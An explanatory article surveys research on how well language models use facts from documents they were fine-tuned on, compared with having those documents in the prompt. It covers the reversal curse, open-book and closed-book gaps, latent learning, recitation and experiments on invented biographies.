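# Knowledge generalisation from fine-tuning on documents

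## What does it mean for a model to know a document?

Knowledge generalisation from fine-tuning is the degree to which a language model, after further training on a text, can use the facts in that text for more than repeating it. This matters in practice for documents that people query repeatedly, such as the technical manuals, scientific literature and legal texts that Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026) mention in *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*. A model can reread such a document for every question, which works well but takes computation each time. If training on the document once worked as well, the model could answer later questions without rereading it, which would take less computation.

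A model trained on a document usually can't use its facts as flexibly as a model with the document in its prompt (the text a user supplies along with a question). Take the sentence "Dora Pellick designed the lighthouse at Port Hallam in 1931." The woman and the town are fictional, so no model has already been trained on this fact. With the sentence in its prompt, an ordinary model can easily answer who designed the lighthouse at Port Hallam. If the same model is instead trained on the sentence, without it in the prompt, it can complete "Dora Pellick designed the lighthouse at" with "Port Hallam in 1931", but it is likely to name someone else when asked who designed the lighthouse. On reversed questions like this one, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, measured near-perfect scores with the text in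 the prompt and near-zero scores after training on it.

### Weights and prompts

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. During training, a program compares those probabilities with the token that actually followed. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, summed over the text:

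loss = −Σ log p(tᵢ₊₁ | t₁, …, tᵢ)

If the model gives "Hallam" a probability of 1% after "Dora Pellick designed the lighthouse at Port", the loss on that token is 4.6. If the probability is 90%, the loss is 0.1. After each batch of text, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the loss. The loss measures how well the model predicts this text in this order, not how well it answers questions about the text.

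When a model answers a question, it can use facts stored in its weights during training or facts given in the prompt. Researchers call these in-weights and in-context information. In-context information is available only while the prompt is present.

Pretraining, the first and longest round of training, uses trillions of tokens of general text. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a chosen, usually small, set of texts. When those texts are plain documents and the loss is still next-token loss, it is usually called continued pretraining. Developers have used it to adapt models to whole fields such as law and medicine, with billions of tokens. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) studies a collection of 265 articles and short books totalling 1.3 million tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of the smallest field-wide collection it lists.

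Many experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a kind of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it freezes the original weights and trains small matrices to add to them. A set of these matrices is called an adapter. Retrieval involves no training. Instead, a search program finds passages relevant to the question and places them in the prompt.

### Five tests for one sentence

In an open-book test, the model answers questions with the source text in the prompt, while in a closed-book test it answers the same questions without the text. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022) compare the two to a student's exams in *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*. Closed-book tests vary widely in difficulty, and the table below lists some about Dora Pellick, roughly from easy to hard. The last row assumes a separate training document which states that Port Hallam is on the island of Ossel.

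| Test | What the model gets | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recitation | "Dora Pellick designed the lighthouse at" | Port Hallam in 1931 |
| Reworded question | Which lighthouse is the work of Dora Pellick? | The one at Port Hallam |
| Reversed question | Who designed the lighthouse at Port Hallam? | Dora Pellick |
| Inference | In which century did Dora Pellick work? | The twentieth |
| Multi-hop question | On which island does Dora Pellick's lighthouse stand? | Ossel |

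Models learn to recite text easily. The standard test, also used in *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025), is to split a training text in two, give the model the first part and check whether it produces the second exactly. In *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (2023), most models did this almost perfectly for ordinary sentences after three exposures.

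Extraction means giving a stored fact in answer to a question whose wording differs from the training text. It requires more than recitation, for which a model only has to learn what follows one particular string of words. Sun and colleagues give the example of a student asked "what is the tenth decimal of π?" Textbooks are unlikely to state the answer, but many print the opening digits, so the student has to recite them and count. A language model can fail after a much smaller change of wording. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, fine-tuned a small model on statements about invented capitals. The model completed "The capital of X is" correctly 99.5% of the time, but never completed "- Capital of X:" correctly.

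A reversed question is hard for a separate reason. Training on the sentence raises the probability of "Port Hallam" after "Dora Pellick", without a comparable increase for "Dora Pellick" after "Port Hallam". *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave this failure its name. For the inference, the model must recall the date and work from it, because the answer "the twentieth" appears nowhere in the training text. The multi-hop question is harder still because the model must supply the link between the two documents, Port Hallam, which appears in neither the question nor the answer.

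Accuracy can drop steeply when questions are less direct. In *Bidirectional LMs are Better Knowledge Memorizers?* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues turned 12,290 facts from Wikipedia's "Did you know" column into questions of several kinds. One fact is that Kanye West originally wrote the chorus of "Gold Digger" from a female point of view. The direct question asks for the name of the song, and a reworded version asks the same with synonyms. The multi-hop version replaces West's name with a description of an American artist, born in 1977, who reshaped hip-hop. One 770-million-parameter model, trained to fill in blanked-out parts of the facts, answered 46% of the direct questions, 33% of the reworded ones and 4% of the multi-hop ones.

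### The gap, and the share of it that training recovers

Write O for open-book accuracy and C for closed-book accuracy. The gap is the difference:

gap = O − C

To judge a training method one wants to know how much of the gap it removed. With C₀ for closed-book accuracy before training and C₁ for the same after training,

share recovered = (C₁ − C₀) / (O − C₀)

In a hypothetical example, a model might answer 10% of the questions closed-book before training, 90% with the text in the prompt, and 50% closed-book after training. Training then recovered 40 points of the 80-point gap, or 50%. At 100%, the model would do as well from memory as with the text in the prompt.

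Cho and colleagues report all three quantities for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on questions about research papers. They score answers by F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer that runs from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.148 without the paper and 0.764 with it. After training with the best of the methods they compared, it scored 0.558 without the paper, which is 67% of the gain from having the paper. Yang and colleagues report 80% for their articles and books. The documents, questions and scoring rules all differ, so we can't rank the two methods by these percentages.

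O deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because an open-book score that depends on a retrieval system measures searching as well as reading. When Zhang and colleagues had a search program pick three Wikipedia articles per question, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 2% to only 26% on the direct questions, and a ceiling that low would make any training method look good.

Training also changes the open-book score, O. *Mostly Reading* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) trained 150 adapters, each on one Wikipedia article with eight questions about it, and tested each adapter on four further questions. Average closed-book F1 rose from 0.320 to 0.399, while open-book F1 rose from 0.504 to 0.822, so the gap between them more than doubled. The adapters recovered 43% of the gap when O was the untrained model's open-book score, but 16% when it was their own. Most of the open-book rise came from getting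 better at extracting answers from any text in the prompt, since an adapter trained on an unrelated document achieved 82% of it. The untrained model's score is therefore the safer choice for O.

### What distorts the scores

Even the modest closed-book rise in that experiment is doubtful evidence of knowledge, because practice with the questions had taught the adapters what form an answer takes. Adapters trained on the questions alone scored 0.426 closed-book, higher than those trained on the article as well. Pulici and colleagues then rewrote the test facts as sentences with a blank, a format new to every adapter. On this test, the adapters trained with the article scored 0.094 above the untrained model, while the question-only adapters scored 0.132 below it.

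Multiple-choice tests let a model score by guessing. With four options, a model that knows nothing scores 25%. The share formula corrects for this by subtracting the score before training, but it does not correct for a model that learns to guess better. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained models on documents about invented events and found that four-option accuracy rose almost as much for invented events kept out of training as for the events in the documents. They could not cleanly separate learning the facts from learning the style of the documents. Well-chosen wrong options help. Lampinen and colleagues use statements that are true of something else in the same dataset, so that a model cannot find the answer from local word associations.

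Facts that a model already knows from pretraining also make test results harder to interpret. In an example about Super Bowl 50 from *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), the untrained model gets several questions right without the passage because the game is famous. Prior knowledge raises open-book scores as well, and *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) points out that such a score cannot show whether a correct answer came from the passage or from the weights. The common precaution is to invent the facts. Lampinen and colleagues even replace nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also ask a strong model every question without the document, and keep only the ones it cannot answer for their multiple-choice tests. With real facts, one option is to sort the questions by whether their answers occur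 in the pretraining data, as *NanoKnow* (2026) does.

Some questions are unclear without the document they were written about. If a question asks "Where was he born?" and the biography isn't in the prompt, the model can't tell who "he" is. A wrong closed-book answer then widens the gap between open-book and closed-book accuracy without providing evidence about what the weights contain. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by starting each of the 4,609 questions on their collection with the title and author of the work.

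### Recognising an answer and producing it

A model that cannot produce an answer may still pick it out of a list, but the reverse can also happen, so neither format is reliably easier. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained models on one-sentence facts about invented celebrities. When the name came first in training, Llama 3 8B scored 2.7 out of 100 at producing the name from the description, but chose the right name from four options 78.3% of the time. An open question alone would have missed that knowledge. When the description came first, the same model scored 86.1 at producing the name but chose correctly only 31.4% of the time, not far above chance.

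In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tracked the two abilities during training. They invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and phrased each in ten ways. They then fine-tuned eight open models, two sizes from each of four families, on those statements alone. After every pass through the data, they tested recall (what is the cure?) and recognition (is Hoibalbali the cure?). The recognition score gave equal weight to accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, so a model that always answered yes would score 50%.

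Recognition came before recall in all four model families at both sizes. For part of the training, a model could recognise facts at well above chance while its recall was near zero. This gap usually shrank with more training, though in the smaller Phi-4 model it never closed. The loss could fall steadily while the gap opened, peaked and closed, so the loss alone was not enough to tell whether a model could recall the facts or only recognise them.

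Recognition also lasted better. After further training on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences, recall collapsed, while recognition declined gradually and levelled off at a higher level than recall. After retraining on a changed answer, the models produced the new answer but still accepted both the old and the new.

The evidence from commercial models is weaker. Davidson and colleagues tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models on stock index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. Averaged over the three subjects, GPT 5.4 recalled 45% of the answers and scored 73% on recognition. Guessing could explain almost all of this difference, since a model that knew 46% of the answers and guessed the rest with 50% accuracy would also score 73%. It could also explain almost all of the difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro's averages of 65% and 83%. The basketball results are stronger evidence. On games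 from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, accepted correct scores 80% of the time and rejected wrong ones 88% of the time, which is a bigger improvement than guessing would produce.

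## How much better do models use a text in the prompt than one they were trained on?

A fair comparison gives a model the same new facts in two ways, as training data and as part of the prompt, and asks it the same questions each time. Lampinen and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, this way on several sets of invented facts. The model usually answered better with the text in the prompt, but the advantage ranged from almost nothing to almost the full range of possible scores, depending on the question.

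### Nonsense facts in a real structure

Their largest dataset starts from 110 real categories of animals and objects, along with their properties and relations. Nonsense words replace the real ones, so "dogs are a type of mammal" becomes "gruds are a type of abmes". The researchers wrote these facts up as 2,200 short articles, roughly in the style of Wikipedia, and made sure every fact needed for the tests appeared in at least one.

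The easiest test rewords a training fact but keeps its two terms in the same order. Reversals swap the terms. After training on "gruds are a type of abmes", the model should prefer "abmes include gruds" to false alternatives. Syllogisms join two facts. If gruds are abmes and abmes are rony (warm-blooded), then gruds are rony. In the hardest test, the only training fact about a category is which larger category it belongs to, and the model has to infer the rest.

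Three smaller datasets each test one kind of inference. One contains a hundred comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and another contains 69 pairs of premises such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." The third comes from Berglund and colleagues and describes invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The training text always gives the tested celebrities' names before their descriptions, and the model must then produce the name from the description.

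The researchers fine-tuned the model for 200 to 1,000 steps. In the other condition, they put the whole dataset in the prompt, or a random eighth of it if it was large, so the model still had to find the relevant sentence among many others. In both conditions, they scored the model by the probability it gave to each possible answer, without showing it the list of options.

The near-perfect and near-zero scores on reversed questions mentioned earlier come from the celebrity test, where guessing among the four names would have scored 25%. The prompt's advantage was smaller on the nonsense comparisons. The nonsense words may partly explain this, because the in-context score on the celebrity test also fell considerably when the researchers gave the celebrities nonsense names.

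The fine-tuned model did better than chance on the simple syllogisms. Some of these need only word association. A model trained on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may assign a high probability to "All X include Z" without any logic. Association gives wrong answers for most other forms, such as those with "some" in place of "all", and on these the model did much better with the text in the prompt than after fine-tuning.

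On the large dataset, having the text in the prompt worked slightly better than fine-tuning for rewordings and much better for reversals and syllogisms. It made hardly any difference for the categories with only one known fact, where neither method did well. The advantage also depends on the model. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse on some tests, including the syllogisms, with the text in its prompt than after fine-tuning.

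On the same dataset, the fine-tuned model scored above chance on reversals, perhaps because it could infer the answer from related facts. In the real-world version, a model tested on "eagles are a type of bird" might have trained on that fact only as "birds include eagles", but it would also have trained on "eagles have wings". That makes "bird" a good guess even if the model can't reverse the original sentence. The facts about celebrities are isolated, so they don't allow this kind of inference.

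### Adding inferences to the training data

Since the model could draw many of these inferences with the text in its prompt, Lampinen and colleagues had a language model draw them in advance and added them to the training data. They did this in two ways. First, they asked for rewordings and reversals of a single sentence, so that "trillips are taller than zax" also yielded "zax are shorter than trillips". Second, they put the full training set in the prompt and asked for everything that followed from one document combined with the rest.

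Fine-tuning on the enlarged dataset raised the score on reversed celebrity facts to about the in-context level, and on many of the other tests it did better than putting the original text in the prompt. Even the scores on reworded facts improved. In a comparison on the large dataset, the instruction that used all the documents generally worked best.

Splitting the enlarged documents into single sentences and training on each separately also helped. If a document states a fact in three ways, the model can predict the second and third statements from the first, so they produce little loss and change the weights little. The researchers suggest that splitting avoids this. Without the added inferences, splitting sometimes lowered the scores.

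Some of the answers may already be in the generated text, so a high score after this treatment doesn't show that the model can make new inferences from its weights. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, tested this with the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained it on two sets of nonsense facts with similar structures but different names, and added inferences for only one of them. On the other set, the model did no better than after ordinary fine-tuning, so each new document would need its own inferences. Yang and colleagues' much larger rewriting scheme, EntiGraph, also generates new text from every document.

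### Retrieval and fine-tuning in 2023

*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) is an earlier paper that compared the two methods on real news. The researchers collected Wikipedia articles about events in the United States from August to November 2023, after their models' training data ended. GPT-4 wrote multiple-choice questions about individual passages, and the researchers kept 910 after checking them by hand. They tested three open models with 7 billion parameters each. They trained one version of each model on the articles for up to five passes, and another version also on ten paraphrases of every passage. For retrieval, they paired the unchanged model with a search system.

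| Model | Unchanged | Trained on articles | Trained with paraphrases | Unchanged, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 87.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 58.5% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 87.6% |

Training Mistral on the articles alone recovered 6% of the gap between the unchanged model's scores with and without retrieval. Adding the paraphrases raised this to 27%. Llama 2's score fell after training on the articles alone, to below the 25% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning also lowered Mistral's score with retrieval, to 81.0% with the articles alone and 83.0% with the paraphrases added.

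These questions suited retrieval unusually well, because each was written from a passage the search program could find. Ovadia and colleagues also used existing exam questions in five subjects, including anatomy and prehistory, with Wikipedia articles on each subject. Retrieval beat fine-tuning in 28 of the 30 comparisons, but by a smaller margin. When Mistral answered the anatomy questions without worked examples, it scored 55.6% with neither method, 57.0% after fine-tuning and 68.1% with retrieval. The models had probably already learned much of this material in pretraining, and the search program was not guaranteed to find a passage that answered the question.

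### Passages from a model's own pretraining data

Pretraining often presents a fact in many different documents, so it might leave a smaller gap than fine-tuning does. *NanoKnow* tested this with nanochat, a family of small models whose pretraining data is public. It asked the models questions whose answers appear in that data, with and without a passage of about 200 words from a pretraining document that contained the answer. The table gives average accuracy at each model size, as graded by another language model, on two standard question sets, Natural Questions (from Google searches) and SQuAD (from Wikipedia passages).

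| Model size (parameters) | Natural Questions, no passage | Natural Questions, with passage | SQuAD, no passage | SQuAD, with passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 561 million | 0.9% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| 1.9 billion | 22.5% | 48.4% | 17.1% | 54.6% |
| 2.2 billion | 27.7% | 52.4% | 22.2% | 58.1% |

Including the passage in the prompt roughly doubled accuracy on Natural Questions and more than doubled it on SQuAD. As the models grew, the average relative improvement fell from 2.4 times to 1.9 times on Natural Questions and from 4.4 times to 2.6 times on SQuAD. The researchers concluded that smaller models benefit more, but this is misleading for the smallest models, which scored near zero without the passage and only about one percentage point higher with it. The two larger sizes gained about 25 points on Natural Questions and 36 or 37 on SQuAD.

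Having the passage in the prompt helped less when the answer had appeared often in pretraining. Without a passage, the larger models were more than twice as accurate on answers found in over 50 pretraining documents as on those found in five or fewer. With a passage, accuracy still rose with frequency, but less steeply, especially on SQuAD.

A search program also would not always find passages as good as the ones in this experiment. When the researchers gave one of the 1.9-billion-parameter models an irrelevant passage, its score on Natural Questions fell to 19.4%, from 22.6% with no passage. With the right passage followed by four irrelevant ones, it scored 37.8%, compared with 49.2% for the right passage alone.

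### Information that the training task did not need

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, offer an explanation that starts from experiments on rats in the 1920s and later. A rat that was neither hungry nor thirsty would explore a maze and ignore the food and water in it. When the experimenters put it back hungry, it ran straight to the food. It had learned where the food was while it had no use for knowing, which psychologists call latent learning.

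The researchers argue that neural networks mostly fail to learn in this way. Training adjusts the weights to make the model better at the training task, and a fact learned for one task may not be available for a sufficiently different one. A text in the prompt avoids this limitation because the model processes it together with the new question.

On this account, reversed questions are one case of a wider failure. A model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" can answer "Who did Plato teach?" from memory, and it can answer "Who taught Aristotle?" when the sentence is in its prompt. It has therefore stored the fact and can reverse it when it is in the prompt, but the account predicts that it will usually fail the second question from memory.

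To test the idea beyond reversals, the researchers trained small models from scratch on 4,096 invented codes, each of which replaces 40 symbols with others. The training data contained the full definition of every code, along with messages encoded in it. For some codes, certain symbols never appeared in the messages encoded during training. After training, the models could encode these symbols with the definition in the prompt, but scored close to zero on them without it. The models had not simply ignored this part of the definition, since the loss covered every symbol and they could recite the definitions.

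They also trained a model on 20,000 relations between invented entities, together with the reversed versions of all but 200. The model scored close to zero on the 200 missing reversals, despite 19,800 examples of the pattern in its training data. It did very well when it was trained and tested with relevant documents in the prompt, mixed with irrelevant ones. The researchers chose the relevant documents themselves, so the result shows what perfect retrieval could achieve.

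When the researchers removed training examples that contained both directions of a relation in the same text, the model with retrieval scored only about 12% on the missing reversals. So models, at least small ones like these, also have to learn to use their prompts flexibly.

Models trained without retrieval could still use associations. In a larger version of the nonsense categories, they did fairly well on missing facts when similar entities had similar properties, but their scores fell when the wrong answers fitted those associations as well as the right ones. This supports the earlier explanation for why fine-tuning sometimes succeeds at reversals.

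The account's main weakness is that it doesn't specify how different a new task must be before training fails to prepare the model for it, which makes failures easier to explain afterwards than to predict. Lampinen and colleagues leave this question to future work.

The account does fit evidence that fine-tuning can work better when the test closely matches the training task. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, gave 18 open models strings of symbols generated by an invented grammar. They tested whether the models gave new grammatical strings a higher probability than strings made ungrammatical by a single edit. Fine-tuning beat putting the examples in the prompt for most models and came close to a perfect score with enough examples. When the researchers tested the models on changed grammars, the two methods did about equally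 well, and both succeeded only on the grammar most similar to the original.

An older result on classifying pairs of sentences is similar. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning on examples beat putting them in the prompt at most model sizes. With 16 examples, a 30-billion-parameter model given them in its prompt did about as well as fine-tuned models with 6.7 billion parameters. In both experiments, the models had to learn a pattern and apply it to new cases of the same kind. The prompt has its clearest advantage when a model must instead take a particular fact and use it for something else.

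### Scoring, repetition and learning rate

The most extreme result, a near-zero score on the celebrity test, is partly due to how the researchers scored answers. The fine-tuned model did worse than guessing because it always favoured names it had learned to produce at the end of a training sentence, and the correct names had appeared only at the beginning. The score therefore reflects this bias as well as a failure to reverse the facts.

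Chaudhry and colleagues removed this bias by adding training examples in which the model had to produce a random name from the full list. They also had the model write out its answers, instead of comparing the probabilities of fixed options. Ordinary fine-tuning still failed on the reversed questions, even with 16 attempts at each, so the scoring alone doesn't explain the failure. The model did best with the text in its prompt.

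Scoring affects how well the remedies seem to work. Chaudhry and colleagues asked for every correct answer to each question about the nonsense categories, and even models trained with added inferences did poorly at first. These models scored substantially higher after further training that rewarded correct and complete answers, so some of what looked like missing knowledge was evidently difficulty in producing the full list.

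Too little repetition is a weaker explanation. Each nonsense comparison in the first study appeared in ten training examples with different opening words. In the *Latent learning* experiments, Lampinen and colleagues tried much larger training batches, so the model saw many more tokens in the same number of steps. It still failed on the missing reversals and code symbols.

Training on paraphrases helps models answer ordinary questions. In Ovadia and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on the news questions rose steadily with the number of paraphrases for all three models. But paraphrases that keep the same order may not help with reversals. In a post about their experiments, Berglund and colleagues say they tried training on multiple paraphrases of each fact, and the models still failed to reverse them.

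The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, and the length of training are harder to rule out. Ghosh and colleagues criticise several earlier comparisons for stopping fine-tuning after one to five passes through the data, and some of their own models needed dozens of passes to reach their best score. Ovadia and colleagues searched for a good learning rate between 0.000001 and 0.00005 but trained for no more than five passes, so longer training might have narrowed the gap they found.

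In the controlled study, Lampinen and colleagues generally used a learning rate of 0.0003 for the factual datasets, and another rate might have changed the scores somewhat. But after fine-tuning on the enlarged dataset, the same model scored almost perfectly on the reversed celebrity facts, so it could learn these answers by fine-tuning when the training data included the inferences.

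## Why can a model recite a text and still fail questions about it?

A model may fail a closed-book question because training never stored the fact, or because the question doesn't bring out a fact that the weights contain. Recitation helps to separate these cases. If a model can complete the training sentence but can't answer the question, it has stored the fact in some form but fails to extract it.

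### BART's recitations and answers

Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, compared recitation and question answering in BART, an early language model that learns by restoring blanked-out text. They first trained it on Wikipedia passages with 30% of the tokens blanked out. They tested recitation by blanking out the words that answered questions about each passage. They then trained the model on questions about most of the passages and tested it on questions about the rest. The table shows the share of blanks that BART restored before question training, and the share of test questions that human judges said it answered correctly.

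| Passages | Blanks restored | Questions answered | Questions answered without training on the passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 87.3% | 30.0% | 0.0% |
| 160 | 72.6% | 6.5% | 4.3% |
| 547 | 66.3% | 6.9% | 4.9% |

The smallest set had only ten test questions, so 30% is three correct answers. On the two larger sets, training on the passages raised accuracy on the questions by only about two percentage points, although BART could restore most of the blanks in the passages. With 6,020 passages, it could restore only 3.9% of the blanks, so many facts in large collections were not stored well enough even to be recited.

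Wang and colleagues suggested that the question might fail to activate the right memory, or that the question training might have corrupted it. After question training, BART restored only 10.9% of the blanks in the 160 passages, down from 72.6%, which supports corruption. But the model might have kept the facts and got used to writing short answers instead of passages.

The researchers put different markers around passages and questions to keep the two tasks apart. With these markers, BART still restored 51.4% of the blanks after question training but answered only 10.8% of the questions. Corruption of the memorised text therefore can't explain most of the failure on this set. On the other two sets, the markers preserved much less of BART's ability to recite, so corruption remains a possible explanation there.

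### Reciting before answering

If the problem is activation, having the model write out the relevant passage before it answers should help. Wang and colleagues trained BART to do this. When asked what Southern California is often abbreviated as, the ordinary version answered "Southern California", while the version trained to recite wrote out the sentence containing "SoCal" and then answered correctly. Accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.0% on the smallest set, from 6.5% to 20.4% on the middle one and from 6.9% to 11.8% on the largest, so the model still failed most of the questions.

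Larger models can recite before answering without extra training if the prompt contains a few examples. Sun and colleagues found that this raised the score of PaLM, a Google model with 62 billion parameters, from 25.8% to 28.7% on Natural Questions. The score of Codex, an OpenAI model, rose from 31.5% to 35.8%, but reached 49.3% when the prompt contained the correct passage. Some of the gain from recitation may come from voting, because the method generated 20 recitations per question and took the most common answer.

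An analysis of another model's errors on trivia questions suggests that recitation is the weak step. For 21% of the questions, none of the 20 recitations contained the answer. For only 6%, at least one recitation contained the answer but the model never gave it.

Reasoning models also recall simple facts better when they generate a long text before answering. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons for this in Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of which is extra computation. With reasoning switched off, the model's accuracy on a set of hard factual questions was 20.6%. When they replaced the reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy was 26.2%. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the length mattered.

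Reasoning also helps because related facts make the answer easier to recall. The researchers extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed statements that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the improvement in the chance that at least one of many attempts was right. However, reasoning that contained invented facts led to wrong answers more often.

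### One hundred thousand invented biographies

BART had already learned from a large body of text, and the Wikipedia passages differed in many ways, so those experiments couldn't isolate what makes a stored fact hard to extract. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models from scratch on text about invented people.

One experiment used 100,000 invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. The employer determined a sixth fact, the city where the person worked. A program then wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, choosing the sentence for each fact from about 50 templates. For example, Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park.

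The researchers trained the main model, which had 124 million parameters, on the biographies for about 540 passes. By the end, it predicted the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy. They then trained it on six questions about each of half the people, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?", and tested it on the same questions about the other half. The model had memorised the biographies of this second group but had never trained on questions about them.

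With one biography per person, always in the same order, the model answered 9.7% of these test questions correctly. This figure overstates how much it could extract. It got 33% of the birth dates right, and always answering "New York" would score 13.7% on the city of work. Those two scores alone would give an average of about 8% over the six questions. A model with 682 million parameters and 1,350 passes through the biographies did no better, although fine-tuning could make its answers nearly perfect for the people included in the question training.

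The researchers then changed the biographies while keeping the model and the training settings the same.

| Biographies of each person | Test questions answered |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts in the same order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One, with the facts in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five, reworded, with the facts in the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
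| Five, reworded and in different orders | 96.6% |

Training length didn't change, so the improvement came from variety rather than more text. Reordering the sentences helped more than rewording them, but only when the sentences about the same person appeared in several orders.

Question training also worked much better when it was included from the start. When the researchers mixed questions about half the people into the training data, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with a single fixed biography per person. It first learned the answers to the training questions, then the biographies of the same people, and only later the biographies of the others. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a student who prepares from past exam papers. Questions made up 80% of the training text, far more than in ordinary pretraining. Later work has tried the less demanding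 approach of teaching question forms before the documents.

### What the model links a fact to

At each token, a model computes a long list of numbers called its internal state. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to extract a piece of information from that state. Allen-Zhu and Li froze the trained model, except for a small adjustment to its input layer, and placed probes just before each of the six facts in a biography.

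In the model trained on single biographies, the probes identified the employer only about 2% of the time at the earlier positions, hardly better than guessing, but were almost always right at the word just before the employer's name. In the model trained on five varied and shuffled biographies, the probes identified all six facts with nearly 100% accuracy from the first position, before the biography had stated any of them. Another set of probes received only the person's name. Their accuracy closely followed the model's accuracy on the test questions across all versions of the biographies.

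Anya's biography shows how this difference arises. In the single version, the model predicts "Meta Platforms" after reading her name, birth date, birth city, university and major, and it can use any combination of these that identifies her. With 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 possible cities, there are over 13 million combinations for 100,000 people, so the date and city together identify almost everyone. Training can therefore bring the loss close to zero by linking Meta to someone born in Princeton on October 2, 1996, without linking it to the name Anya Briar Forger.

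The question "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" contains her name but not the birth date or the city, which would lead the model to "Meta Platforms". Practice with questions about other people doesn't supply these missing words. Reciting the biography first would put them in the model's context, which may partly explain why recitation helped BART. Her birth date is easier to recall because only her name comes before it in the biography.

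Shuffling the facts removes the shortcut, because if one version of the biography states the employer straight after the name, the model can't use the birth date or city to predict it. The name is the only clue available in every version, so training strengthens the link between the name and the employer. The city of work was still the hardest fact to extract in these experiments, apparently because the model could always predict it from the employer.

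### Varied texts about other people

Developers can't always find or write several versions of every text. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore tested whether varied biographies of some people would help a model answer questions about others. They added 100,000 new people, called celebrities, with five reworded and shuffled biographies each. The original 100,000 people still had one shuffled biography each. After training on questions about the celebrities alone, the model correctly answered 86.8% of the questions about the original people, up from 4.4% without the celebrities. In a more realistic version, with biographies written by a Llama model, the score rose from 10.0% to 76.3%.

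The probes showed that the model now linked the original people's facts more directly to their names, although their biographies hadn't changed. The model had evidently learned from the celebrities' biographies a way of storing facts that it also used for the original people. When Wikipedia articles and books replaced the celebrities' biographies, the model still struggled with the questions. The benefit was also smaller when the two groups' biographies had different formats.

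### Evidence from pretrained models

The main limitation of the biography experiments is that the models were small and were trained on little except formulaic biographies. Pretrained models learn from varied texts about many people and events. If the celebrity result holds at that scale, they should be better at extracting facts from a new document they have seen in only one version.

In *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained to memorise documents could answer some questions about them, but far fewer than when it had the documents in its prompt. They trained Llama 2 on Wikipedia articles about films from 2023 until it predicted nearly every token with certainty, and then trained it on questions about other films. Scores on the test questions rose from 9.5% to 30.3% for the version with 7 billion parameters,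 and from 17.2% to 46.4% for the version with 70 billion. These scores are far above the near-zero results for single biographies, and the researchers suggest that pretraining had already taught Llama 2 some skill at extraction. With the article in the prompt, the two versions scored 72.2% and 78.2% before this training, so training closed only 33% and 48% of the gap.

Pretrained models also seem to depend on the preceding words, as the small ones did. In *Where is the answer?*, Saito, Sohn and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 on a similar set of film articles, with questions mixed in. The smallest version answered 40.9% of questions about an article's first sentence exactly right, but only 6% to 12% of questions about later sentences. Later sentences may contain harder facts, so the researchers moved the first sentence to later positions and retrained the model. Accuracy on the same questions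 fell. The later the sentence appeared in training, the worse the model predicted it without the preceding text.

The 70-billion-parameter version did better but had the same weakness, scoring 65.3% for first sentences and 28% or less for later ones. Doubling the length of training helped mainly with facts near the beginning. A larger improvement came from replacing some of the input words with random ones during training, while still requiring the model to predict the original text. This makes each preceding word a less reliable clue, and it raised the smallest version's average score from 14.9% to 30.4%.

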